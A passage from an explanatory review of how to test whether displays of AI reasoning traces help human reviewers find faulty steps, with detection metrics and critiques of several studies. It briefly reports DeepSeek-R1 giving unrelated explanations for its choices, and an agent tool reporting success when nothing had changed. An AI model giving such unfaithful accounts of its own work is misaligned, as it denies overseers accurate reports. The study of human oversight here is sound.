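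Asking the model whether an edit changed its answer is no more reliable. When Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left out the favourite, it acknowledged the plausible inserted reason only 35% of the time. In most other cases, it gave an unrelated explanation. A better check is to compare several answers generated with the edit to several generated without it.

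## How to test whether a display helps people find faulty steps

To test whether a display helps people notice faults, researchers need traces with known faults, readers who don't know where the faults are, and at least two displays to compare. The choice of traces, scoring method and sample size can change which display seems better. The steps below can help with planning a study or judging a published one.

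### Measure five outcomes separately

| Outcome | Question for the reader | Good response to the tile trace |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does this trace contain a fault? | Yes |
| Localization | Where does the fault first occur? | Step 4 |
| Explanation | What is wrong there? | 120 / 12 is 10, not 12 |
| Reliance | Would you accept the answer? If not, what is yours? | No, 50 square feet |
| Ratings | How easy was the trace to follow? | No correct response |

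A reader can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by detecting a fault but attributing it to the wrong step.

Researchers need to decide before the study starts which answers count as locating the faulty step. Under a strict rule for the tile trace, they would accept only step 4 and separately report choices of step 5, which inherits the error. A missing step doesn't appear in the trace, so they might accept the first step after the gap.

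To test whether readers could explain an error, Lim and colleagues asked those who had picked a step to choose from five types of error, only two of which the researchers had put into the traces. A reader who guesses still has a one in five chance of being right, so when the faulty step has a correct value, asking for that value is a better test. Whoever grades written explanations should not know which display the reader used.

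Relying on an answer differs from detecting a faulty step, because a trace can contain a fault and still reach the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two ways to grade reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the answer when the AI is expected to do better than they would. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is appropriate under strategy grading even when the answer is wrong.

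Outcome-graded reliance is easier to measure, but it is a poor measure of how good the final decisions are. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell whether an AI's answer is right and work out their own answer when it is wrong. The AI is right 10% of the time, Avery 80% and Blake 50%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Avery ends up with 82% correct answers and Blake with 55%. A study should therefore also record the reader's own final answer.

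### Count hits and false alarms

Detection requires two rates, one for faulty traces and one for correct traces:

hit rate *H* = faulty traces that readers call faulty / all faulty traces

false-alarm rate *F* = correct traces that readers call faulty / all correct traces

Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right. If *q* is the share of traces that are faulty, then

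accuracy = *q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *F*)

Accuracy therefore depends on *q*, which the researchers choose. Here is an invented example with two displays:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy if 90% of traces are faulty | 87% | 81% |
| Accuracy if 50% of traces are faulty | 75% | 85% |
| Sensitivity *d*′ | 1.5 | 2.1 |

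Display A scores higher than the other display in the first comparison and lower in the second, although readers behave the same way in both. The two displays tie when 75% of the traces are faulty. When 90% are faulty, someone who called every trace faulty without reading any would score 90%, more than readers score with either display.

Zhou and colleagues used this nine-to-one ratio because they wanted each participant to see all nine error types, and they thought that 18 questions, nine faulty and nine correct, would tire people out. They could have kept to ten questions by showing each person five faulty and five correct traces and rotating the error types between participants.

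The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates a reader's ability to tell faulty traces from correct ones, called sensitivity, from their readiness to call a trace faulty. Sensitivity is

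*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For display A this is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53, and for display B it is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of trace apart has a *d*′ of 0.

A second measure, the criterion, describes the reader's threshold for calling a trace faulty:

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Response bias is −0.51 for display A and 0.22 for display B. A negative value means the reader leans towards saying "faulty", and a positive value means the opposite.

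According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), *d*′ is unaffected by a reader's bias toward answering yes or no only if the reader's impressions of faulty and correct traces are both normally distributed with the same spread. Researchers can't check this assumption from yes-or-no answers, but they can if readers rate how sure they are, for example on a six-point scale.

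An interface can change people's threshold for saying yes without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI help, some received an AI recommendation, with or without extra material, and some received evidence to explore but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowing more about the task made people better at distinguishing sets with the theme from sets without it, but didn't prevent the shift.

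The red marks in a system like ReasonDiag could plausibly have a similar effect, making readers more likely to call a trace faulty without making them better at distinguishing faulty traces from sound ones. In a study that reported only hits, this would look like a success.

### Choose the share of faulty traces

The share of traces that are faulty also affects how people behave. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage X-rays. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell when a target was present, changed only slightly, and the change was not significant.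 Shifts in criterion tended to be larger in small studies, so 1.8 may be too high, and reading a trace is a different task from searching an image. Still, a hit rate from a study in which most traces are faulty probably won't hold when faults are rare.

For example, if readers of display B kept the same sensitivity but raised their criterion from 0.22 to 0.8, their hit rate would fall from 80% to 60% and their false-alarm rate from 10% to 3%.

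Targets can be far rarer in real tasks than in laboratory ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America. Laboratory searches typically have a target in 50% of trials, or in every trial if people have to locate it.

Making half the traces faulty is a sensible choice for comparing displays because it provides plenty of data on both rates. At a more realistic share, such as 5%, collecting 180 judgments of faulty traces would take 3,600 judgments in total. A smaller follow-up with rare faults could at least check whether readers become more reluctant to report them.

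Researchers should also avoid telling participants after each trace whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback was associated with a larger shift in the criterion. Researchers should ask participants specifically about a fault that affects the answer, since a long trace may well contain a mistake that the model later abandoned.

Each participant needs to see several correct traces, because with only one, their false-alarm rate can only be 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts and 1 to both the faulty-trace and correct-trace counts. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this rule with an alternative in simulations, and Stanislaw and Todorov say the rule works reasonably well.

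But no correction can make up for missing data. A participant who calls eight of nine faulty traces faulty and judges only one correct trace has a *d*′ of 1.71 if they get the correct trace right and 0.36 if they don't. That one answer changes the score by more than twice the difference between displays A and B. Pooling answers across participants helps, as does a multilevel model, which analyses everyone's answers together while allowing for differences between people.

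### Count localization in two ways

Researchers can divide the number of correctly located faults by all faulty traces or by only those that readers called faulty:

*L*(all) = correctly located faults / all faulty traces

*L*(flagged) = correctly located faults / faulty traces that readers called faulty

*L*(all) equals *H* × *L*(flagged), but the display with the higher *L*(all) can have the lower *L*(flagged). Suppose readers of display A call 90 of 100 faulty traces faulty and locate the fault in 72, while readers of display B call 80 faulty and locate the fault in 68.

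| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| *L*(all) | 72% | 68% |
| *L*(flagged) | 80% | 85% |

Display B looks better on *L*(flagged) partly because the measure leaves out the 20 faults its readers missed, which were probably the hardest to find. *L*(all) is the better main measure for someone who wants to know how many faults people will find. Neither measure counts false alarms, so the study has to report those too.

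A reader who picks one of *k* steps at random has a 1/*k* chance of being right. That chance is 25% for a four-step trace, 12.5% for the eight-step tile trace and 0.6% for a trace of 154 steps. If a display merges the tile trace into two sections and readers only have to name the section, they can get 50% by guessing. Scores from displays with different numbers of steps are therefore not comparable. One solution is to have everyone mark the faulty sentence in the original wording, whichever display they used.

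Readers rarely guess at random. A reader who suspects an arithmetic error will choose among the calculations, which raises the chance of a correct guess if the fault is in a calculation and lowers it otherwise. The 1/*k* rate is a useful baseline, but beating it doesn't prove that readers understood the fault.

### Prepare the traces

Researchers can put a fault into a correct trace, which tells them exactly where it is and lets them balance the types of error. Zhou and colleagues' nine types include miscounting, using the wrong operator and leaving out a step. But an injected error may look out of place. If someone changes only step 4 of the tile trace, from 10 feet to 12 feet, step 5 will still multiply 5 by 10, and a reader can find the fault by noticing the mismatch. Carrying the wrong number through to the answer is closer to what a model would do.

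Natural errors are more realistic than injected ones, but a trace may contain several, and experts may disagree about where the reasoning first goes wrong. If each display shows a different trace, natural errors are also hard to match between displays. A reasonable compromise is to use injected errors for the main comparison and then test the best displays on a smaller set of natural errors, with at least two people locating each error independently.

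Each person can judge more traces if the traces are short, but a study that uses only short traces can't test whether a display helps with the length and repetition that readers complain about. A diagram might distract readers from a five-step calculation but help them follow a 150-step trace, or it might become unreadable at that length. The study should include both short and long traces and report the results separately. It should also record how long people take, because a small gain in accuracy may not be worth twice the reading time.

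To compare displays, researchers should show the same trace in each one, as Zhou and colleagues did with their tagged solutions and Wang and colleagues did with their argument maps. Lim and colleagues instead used a different prompt for each format, and they acknowledge that this changed the length, wording and detail of the traces. Researchers can use this design to compare ways of prompting a model to write out its reasoning, but not to isolate the effect of the display.

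If a display adds summaries, the groups can't all see identical content. One group should therefore get those summaries as plain text, and the software should log whether people open the original wording.

### Choose a baseline and change one feature at a time

| Baseline | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Whether seeing any reasoning helps |
| Raw text | Whether the display improves on an unprocessed trace |
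| Numbered text | Whether the display adds anything to numbered steps |

Readers who see only an answer can still detect a fault by solving the problem themselves, but they can't locate the faulty step because they have no steps to choose from. If they detect faults nearly as well as readers who see the steps, the problems are too easy to show much about displays.

Raw text matters in practice, but it is an easy baseline to beat, especially if participants have to count the steps themselves to type a step number. Numbered text is the fairest comparison for a diagram. It takes little work to produce, and if it works as well as a dependency graph, there is little reason to build the graph.

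Displays often differ from the baseline in several ways at once. Zhou and colleagues' iGraph adds a diagram, colours, playback buttons and a summary of the important numbers, so its advantage over plain text could come from any of these. A study of a system like ReasonDiag could use four groups, each shown either numbered text or a graph, with or without fault marks from the automatic checker. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the graph from that of the fault marks.

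All groups also need the same instructions and practice. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both what they were told before the task and the design of the information during the task significantly affected how well they detected errors.

### Work out how many answers the study needs

Suppose that 66% of readers locate a fault with plain text and 79% with a new display, which is about the gap that Zhou and colleagues found between plain text and iCoT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs approximately

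*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.66 and *p*₂ = 0.79, *n* is about 180 answers per group. A Bonferroni correction for comparing three new displays with the same baseline raises this to about 240.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Nine answers from one person are not, because a careful reader will tend to do well on all of them. If each person gives *m* answers, and *r* is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the required number grows by a factor of

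1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

If each person gives nine answers, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 2.6 times as many answers as it would if they were uncorrelated. Each group then needs about 470 answers, or 53 people instead of 21.

False alarms need a separate sample size calculation. Distinguishing a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 judgments of correct traces per group. If each participant judges only one correct trace, each group needs about 200 people, and a study with 30 per group could easily miss a doubling of false alarms.

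A study needs fewer people if each person uses every display, because differences in ability largely cancel out. But nobody should see the same problem twice. A reader who has worked out from one display that a floor is 50 square feet can reject an answer of 60 in the next without reading the steps. Lim and colleagues showed each participant the same problem in six formats. Randomising the order spread this advantage across the formats but didn't remove it.

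The study also needs enough different traces. If two hundred people judge the same three traces, their results are good evidence about those traces but much weaker evidence about any others.

### Don't use ratings as a substitute for performance

Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people may not use a display they dislike. But people can make more mistakes with the design they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed this in an experiment where participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave a recommendation, along with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients.

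Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, participants got the answer right 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. The difference was small and not significant when the AI was right. A designer who relied on the survey would have chosen the lists, which left people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

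Ratings also changed with the task. Another 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one, in which they predicted what the AI would decide. Their predictions were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but 62% preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, so they favoured the kind that took less effort. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

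Asking readers what the model does in step 4 of the tile trace is also a proxy task, because they can correctly answer that it converts the length to feet without noticing that the conversion is wrong.

Asking participants to think aloud may cause a similar problem. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. The researchers suspect talking made people think harder about the explanations. The group was small, but holding think-aloud sessions separately from the main test would be safer.

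Like the food study, Lim and colleagues' study of reasoning traces found a split between what people preferred and what helped them. But ratings can also match performance. In Zhou and colleagues' study, iGraph came first on both satisfaction and finding errors. Researchers can't tell whether the display people prefer is also the one that helps them most until they measure performance.

To explain such mismatches, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, but can raise confidence even when it doesn't. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out, and a highlighted path lets a person check this quickly. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is little help, because the person still has to find the other two.

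Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either alone. The combination also did better in three others, but it did so even without explanations. The remaining 21 showed no such advantage. This fits the argument well, although they knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

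A study of reasoning traces should include faults that readers can catch from the screen alone, like the division error in the tile trace, and faults that take outside knowledge to catch, like the wrong launch year for Hubble. It should report results for the two kinds separately, because a display could help a lot with the first kind without helping at all with the second.

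## Studies that asked people to find the faulty step

The most direct evidence on finding faults comes from two experiments in which people read faulty reasoning in several formats and identified the wrong step. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every interactive display beat plain text, and a graph scored highest. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, ordinary step-by-step text did best, and some of the more structured formats did much worse. The two teams varied different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

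### Text, pseudo-code and graphs for school mathematics

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. They randomly assigned each student to one of four formats: plain text, iCoT (one step at a time), iPoT (pseudo-code) or iGraph (a node-link diagram). Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school problems. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of injected error. Students who judged a solution incorrect typed the number of the faulty step. They had no time limit.

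The solutions came from a pool of 500, with 50 for each error type and 50 correct ones, and the researchers prepared every solution in all four displays. The results therefore don't depend on a few unusual problems.

| Display | Correct judgments | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
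| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat plain text on both accuracy measures after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is strongest for iGraph (*p* = 0.003 for judgments and *p* < 0.001 for localization) and borderline for iCoT (*p* = 0.047 and *p* = 0.045).

The Mann–Whitney test used for these figures compares every reader of one display with every reader of another and counts how often each side scores higher. With about 31 students in each group, there are roughly 960 pairs. On correct judgments, the iGraph reader scored higher than the plain-text reader in about three-quarters of the pairs, and the iCoT reader did so in about two-thirds, counting a tie as half a win. These are sizeable effects, but many plain-text readers still scored higher than readers with a diagram.

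The three interactive displays did not differ significantly in correct judgments, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than text shown one step at a time. At locating the faulty step, iGraph beat plain text by 19 percentage points and iCoT beat it by 13, which suggests that much of the benefit may not require a diagram.

No two displays differed significantly in time either. The slowest and fastest average times were less than seven seconds apart, while individual times had standard deviations of 36 to 41 seconds.

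### The effect of nine faulty solutions in ten

A student who always answered "incorrect" would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group. A display that only made readers more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover all nine error types without tiring people, but students took only about a minute per solution. Eighteen solutions would have taken less than 20 minutes, so a balanced test may have been feasible, although the instructions and questionnaires also took time.

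The published figures still put limits on how much suspicion could explain. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then

correct judgments = 0.9 × *H* + 0.1 × (1 − *F*)

*F* must lie between 0 and 1, which gives a range for *H*:

| Display | Lowest possible *H* | Highest possible *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71% | 82% |
| iCoT | 78% | 90% |
| iPoT | 81% | 92% |
| iGraph | 84% | 95% |

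The ranges for iGraph and plain text do not overlap, so iGraph readers must have caught a larger share of the faulty solutions. The ranges for the other two displays slightly overlap the range for plain text. These ranges do not show whether iGraph readers also rejected more correct solutions. An appendix chart includes the correct solutions, but each group judged only about 31 of them, so three answers would change the false-alarm rate by about 10 points.

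The 85% accuracy in finding the faulty step is much harder to explain by suspicion. Suspicion could account for a little of the gain, because readers named a step only if they first called the solution faulty. But the solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who called every solution faulty and picked a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time.

The paper does not make clear whether the localization scores cover all faulty solutions or only those that readers called faulty. iGraph ranks above plain text either way. If the scores leave out the faults readers missed, plain-text readers located between 47% and 54% of all faults and iGraph readers between 72% and 81%, a wider gap than the published one.

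### Features that came with the displays

Unlike plain text, all three interactive displays had a problem summary, colour-coded variables and a second panel. These shared features could explain why the three performed so similarly.

Colour is the only one of these features that has been tested separately. Zhou and colleagues took the idea from highlighted chain of thought, a method in which a model tags the facts it takes from the question and the display shows each fact in the same colour in the question and the answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) showed 63 students ten answers each, with or without the highlights, and gave them two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

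| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |

Readers worked faster with highlights but let through many more wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and they estimate that highlights would raise accuracy on realistic collections of questions. Their figures imply a break-even point. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, highlights produce more correct judgments only when

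5.7 × *p* > 17.4 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* has to be above about 75%. Even then, the extra correct judgments come from approving good answers, while readers miss more of the bad ones. Accuracy varied a lot between readers, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, so the true break-even point could be some way from 75%.

If colour had worked the same way in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where only one solution in ten was correct, the interactive displays would have lost about 15 points. Instead, they gained 7 to 12. Either colouring a variable throughout a calculation has a different effect from highlighting facts copied from the question, or the displays' other features more than made up for the harm. A version of iGraph without colour might do even better, but nobody has tested one.

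### Results by type of error

Zhou and colleagues analysed the nine error types separately and found no significant difference between displays for any of them. They conclude that the benefits extend across error types. The interactive displays did tend to score higher on most types, but a lack of significant results is weak support for this conclusion. Each student saw each type only once, so there were only about 31 answers per display for each type. An 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the overall one between plain text and iGraph would have required about 170 answers per display for each type.

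How often readers notice an error can depend heavily on its type. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69% of readers said it contained an error, compared with 66% for invented details and 39% for missing premises or steps. When the explanation had no error, about 16% still reported one.

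The participants did not have to locate the error, and everyone saw the same kind of display, so we can't tell from the study which layout would help with omissions. A graph might help, because a number with no line leading to it stands out, but it might also make an incomplete argument look finished. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine error types, but we would need a much larger sample to tell whether a graph helps.

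### Who the readers were

The students checked mathematics meant for American children in grades 3 to 8. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by comparing their participants to code reviewers, who check work that someone else has written. They argue that checking a solution is a different task from producing one.

The comparison is fair for locating the error, which requires reading the steps. It's less convincing for judging whether a solution is correct, because an undergraduate can solve the problem themselves. Someone checking a proof or diagnosis beyond their ability can't do this, and the experiment provides no evidence about how much a graph would help them.

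### Mistakes in the reported statistics

The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for correct judgments, localization and time. H is the statistic from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks for any difference among the four groups. Three separate sets of scores would almost never give the same H to two decimal places.

The pairwise comparisons roughly imply that, if the groups were equal in size, H should be at least 12 for correct judgments and at least 18 for localization. The printed value therefore probably belongs to correct judgments. It is hard to believe for time, because the differences in time were so small.

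One of the pairwise results for localization also has an impossible U value, 300.8. U is a count of pairs in which each tie counts as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5.

These look like editing mistakes, and the percentages do not depend on them. They are still a reason to reanalyze the data before relying on the borderline iCoT results. The gap between iGraph and plain text is large enough that a misprinted test statistic probably would not change the conclusion.

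### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues compared six formats, each produced by a different way of prompting GPT-5:

- **Direct answer:** the model receives the question with no request for reasoning.
- **Step-by-step text:** the prompt adds "Let's think step by step."
- **Self-consistency:** the model solves the problem five times, and the most common answer wins.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
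- **Least-to-Most:** the model divides the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** the model retrieves a general solution template and applies it to the problem.

All six appeared as text divided into steps. None was a drawn tree or graph.

The problems were school arithmetic, logic puzzles, or factual questions that require combining information from several passages. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140 candidates. Their traces averaged 3.79 steps. For nine of the problems, the researchers put a wrong calculation or a false premise into 42 of the traces.

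The 50 participants were students recruited from courses taught by one of the researchers. Each worked on three problems of one kind and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. They answered questions about the structure of the reasoning for one problem, looked for errors in another and rated their trust in the third. In the error task, they could choose a step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

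The table shows the results of the error task. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts and includes the faulty traces for which readers named no step.

| Format | Faulty traces flagged | Fault located, if reader named a step | Fault located, all faulty traces | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 57.7% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Step-by-step text | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 87.5% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
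| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 (93.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65.2% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 (95.8%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50.0% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73.1% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44.4% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Self-consistency has larger counts because participants judged several solution attempts in that format.

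According to the abstract, simpler traces better support "verification, trust, and interpretability". This holds for locating the faulty step, but only against some of the formats, and it doesn't hold at all for noticing that a trace is faulty. Readers flagged more than 90% of faulty traces in every format, and the rate was lowest for step-by-step text by a trivial margin. Seeing the same problem six times probably helped readers, who could compare a faulty version with a correct one.

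### How much weight the small counts can bear

Lim and colleagues report these rates without significance tests. They stress that Least-to-Most had about 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of step-by-step text, but the counts were five and two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.24. The 95% confidence intervals are 2% to 24% for step-by-step text and 9% to 40% for Least-to-Most.

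The false-alarm measure counts readers who chose "I cannot determine" on a correct trace as well as those who named a step as wrong. Some of the five may only have been unsure.

The formats' false-alarm rates also come from different mixtures of problems. The researchers put errors into factual traces only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so every factual trace in the other four formats was correct. If a third of participants had factual questions, these would make up about 17 of the 26 correct traces in step-by-step text, but a smaller share in Least-to-Most. If people raise fewer false alarms on factual questions than on logic puzzles, the mixtures alone could produce the difference in rates. The paper says it will report results for each kind of problem, but its error-finding tables give only combined figures.

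The evidence for differences in localization is stronger. Fisher's test gives *p* ≈ 0.004 for step-by-step text against Plan-and-Solve, *p* ≈ 0.002 against Buffer of Thoughts, and *p* ≈ 0.61 against Least-to-Most. Including all faulty traces weakens the evidence for a difference from Plan-and-Solve (*p* ≈ 0.01), and the difference from Least-to-Most is still far from significant (*p* ≈ 0.29).

Even the strong results depend on very few traces. Step-by-step text and Plan-and-Solve had six faulty traces each, with about four readers per trace. If the fault happened to be hard to locate in two of the Plan-and-Solve traces, the format would score badly however good it is in general.

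Another result suggests that the Plan-and-Solve traces were unclear. After naming a step, participants chose the kind of error from a list. Among those who had found the right step, none of the 12 who read Plan-and-Solve traces chose the kind of error the researchers had intended, compared with 10 of the 21 who read step-by-step text. The categories may partly explain this, because a wrong number in a plan could reasonably count as a bad assumption or a bad calculation.

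### Preference, trust and agreement

| Format | Preferred overall | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) | Would not verify it (1–5) | Agreement on key step | Agreement on supporting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 people (6%) | 3.32 | 3.66 | 1.84 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Step-by-step text | 11 (22%) | 4.04 | 4.12 | 2.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 3.37 | 3.61 | 2.30 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
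| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 3.88 | 3.62 | 2.64 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 3.52 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 3.54 | 3.08 | 2.48 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Five people had no preference. The agreement columns give Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement.

The paper's main theme is the mismatch between readers' preferences and their performance, but Plan-and-Solve led step-by-step text by only two votes. The results support the narrower claim that Plan-and-Solve was at least as popular as step-by-step text, even though its readers located only half of the faults.

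Thirteen people said Least-to-Most made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, more than chose any other format. Its readers also located the fault in 19 of the 21 cases where they named a step, so it is a poor example of the mismatch.

The reliance and verification ratings are weaker evidence about trust calibration than Lim and colleagues suggest. Participants gave these ratings for a separate problem with no inserted errors. Relying on a correct trace is appropriate, so a high reliance rating doesn't indicate misplaced trust. Measuring calibration would also have required ratings of faulty traces. Lim and colleagues also describe a low willingness to verify the preferred formats, but every format averaged below 3 on a scale where 2 means "I would probably verify it" and 3 means "I am not sure".

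Participants agreed only weakly about which step mattered most to the answer, and often less about which step introduced an important supporting fact. More structure did not increase agreement. Buffer of Thoughts had the lowest agreement on which step mattered most, although it had the highest share of people (64%) who said they could see the reasoning change direction. The 64% includes everyone who named a step, whether or not the reasoning changed direction there.

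People were good at finding errors in step-by-step text, even though they agreed little on the supporting step. This makes sense because a reader can check whether 120 / 12 is 12 without judging how important the line is.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The display of the same reasoning | The prompt, and so the reasoning itself |
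| Drawn diagrams | One of four displays | None |
| Faulty traces | 90% | 43% |
| Types of error | Nine | Two |
| Times each reader saw a problem | Once | Six |
| Localization with ordinary text | 66.1% | 95.5% |

"Structure" means different things in the two studies. iGraph takes a fixed set of calculations and shows which numbers go into each one. Plan-and-Solve and Buffer of Thoughts have the model write an additional plan or template, which the reader also has to read. In the tile trace, a plan would include the step of converting both sides to feet and multiplying them. That step is correct, so the reader would have one more step to consider that does not contain the mistake. It is therefore quite possible that a graph helps readers find the mistake and a written plan hinders them.

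Wording could also matter. Park and colleagues varied the tone of their explanations and found that confident wording lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. A prompt that makes a model write in confident, textbook-like language could have a similar effect, however the text is organised.

The ordinary text also differed between the two studies. Lim and colleagues gave readers a list of steps to choose from, while Zhou and colleagues had them type a number. This difference may partly explain the gap between 66% and 95%, along with the repeated problems and the simpler set of errors. When readers already locate 21 of 22 faults, a better display can hardly improve their accuracy.

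The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is the better guide for deciding how to display an existing trace, because it held the reasoning constant and used many more problems. The other experiment is more useful for deciding how to prompt a model, mainly because it gives a reason not to assume that a plan makes errors easier to find. A study could settle the matter by showing both step-by-step and Plan-and-Solve traces as numbered text and as graphs.

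### Finding faults in long records

Both experiments used traces of about four to seven steps. Chen and colleagues had people use ReasonDiag to diagnose errors in a 97-step trace, but they report ratings of how well the tool helped, not how many people found the right step. Two small studies of agents come closest to a scored test on long material. Agents are models that act through tools such as web browsers and code editors, and their logs record actions and results as well as reasoning.

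*DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool that summarises the logs of a team of agents in three layers, from overall plans down to single operations. Twelve people who had built such systems examined two failed runs for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one with the log in chronological order. They reported 3.67 failures on average with the tool and 2.25 without it, a significant difference. They were also more confident in their findings with the tool (4.50 out of 5) than without it (3.42).

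The researchers had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. They offer agreement between readers as partial evidence that they were. With the tool, 58% of the failures reported for a run were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with the plain log. But the tool labels actions as completed or failed, so people may have agreed because they were following the same labels. If those labels were wrong, readers would make the same mistake, and would agree more and be more confident.

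*AgentStepper* (2026) tested whether people could find known faults. Its debugger shows an agent's run as a series of events, each with a one-sentence summary, and displays the changes the agent makes to files. Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates looked for bugs in two agent programs, with 12 minutes for each. Six used the debugger and six used the original logs. The researchers excluded one debugger user from these tasks because that person had worked with both agents before.

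| | Original logs | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Bug found in the code-repair agent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Bug found in the agent that sets up software | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Median score on questions about another run | 64% | 67% |

The study reports a significant advantage for the debugger on both bugs, but this is doubtful with so few people. Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.24 for each bug and about 0.07 for the two combined, and the combined test treats each person's two attempts as independent.

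The debugger made little difference to how well people answered questions about what an agent had done, but it may have made a large difference to whether they found the fault. This fits the distinction between understanding a trace and finding an error in it.

The debugger also gave people information that was hard to get from the logs. In the code-repair agent, a tool reported success when it had not changed the code. The debugger showed code changes, so a user could see that there were none. Someone reading the log saw only the success message, which would have been just as misleading in a tree or graph of the same log.

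## Studies of understanding, satisfaction and trust

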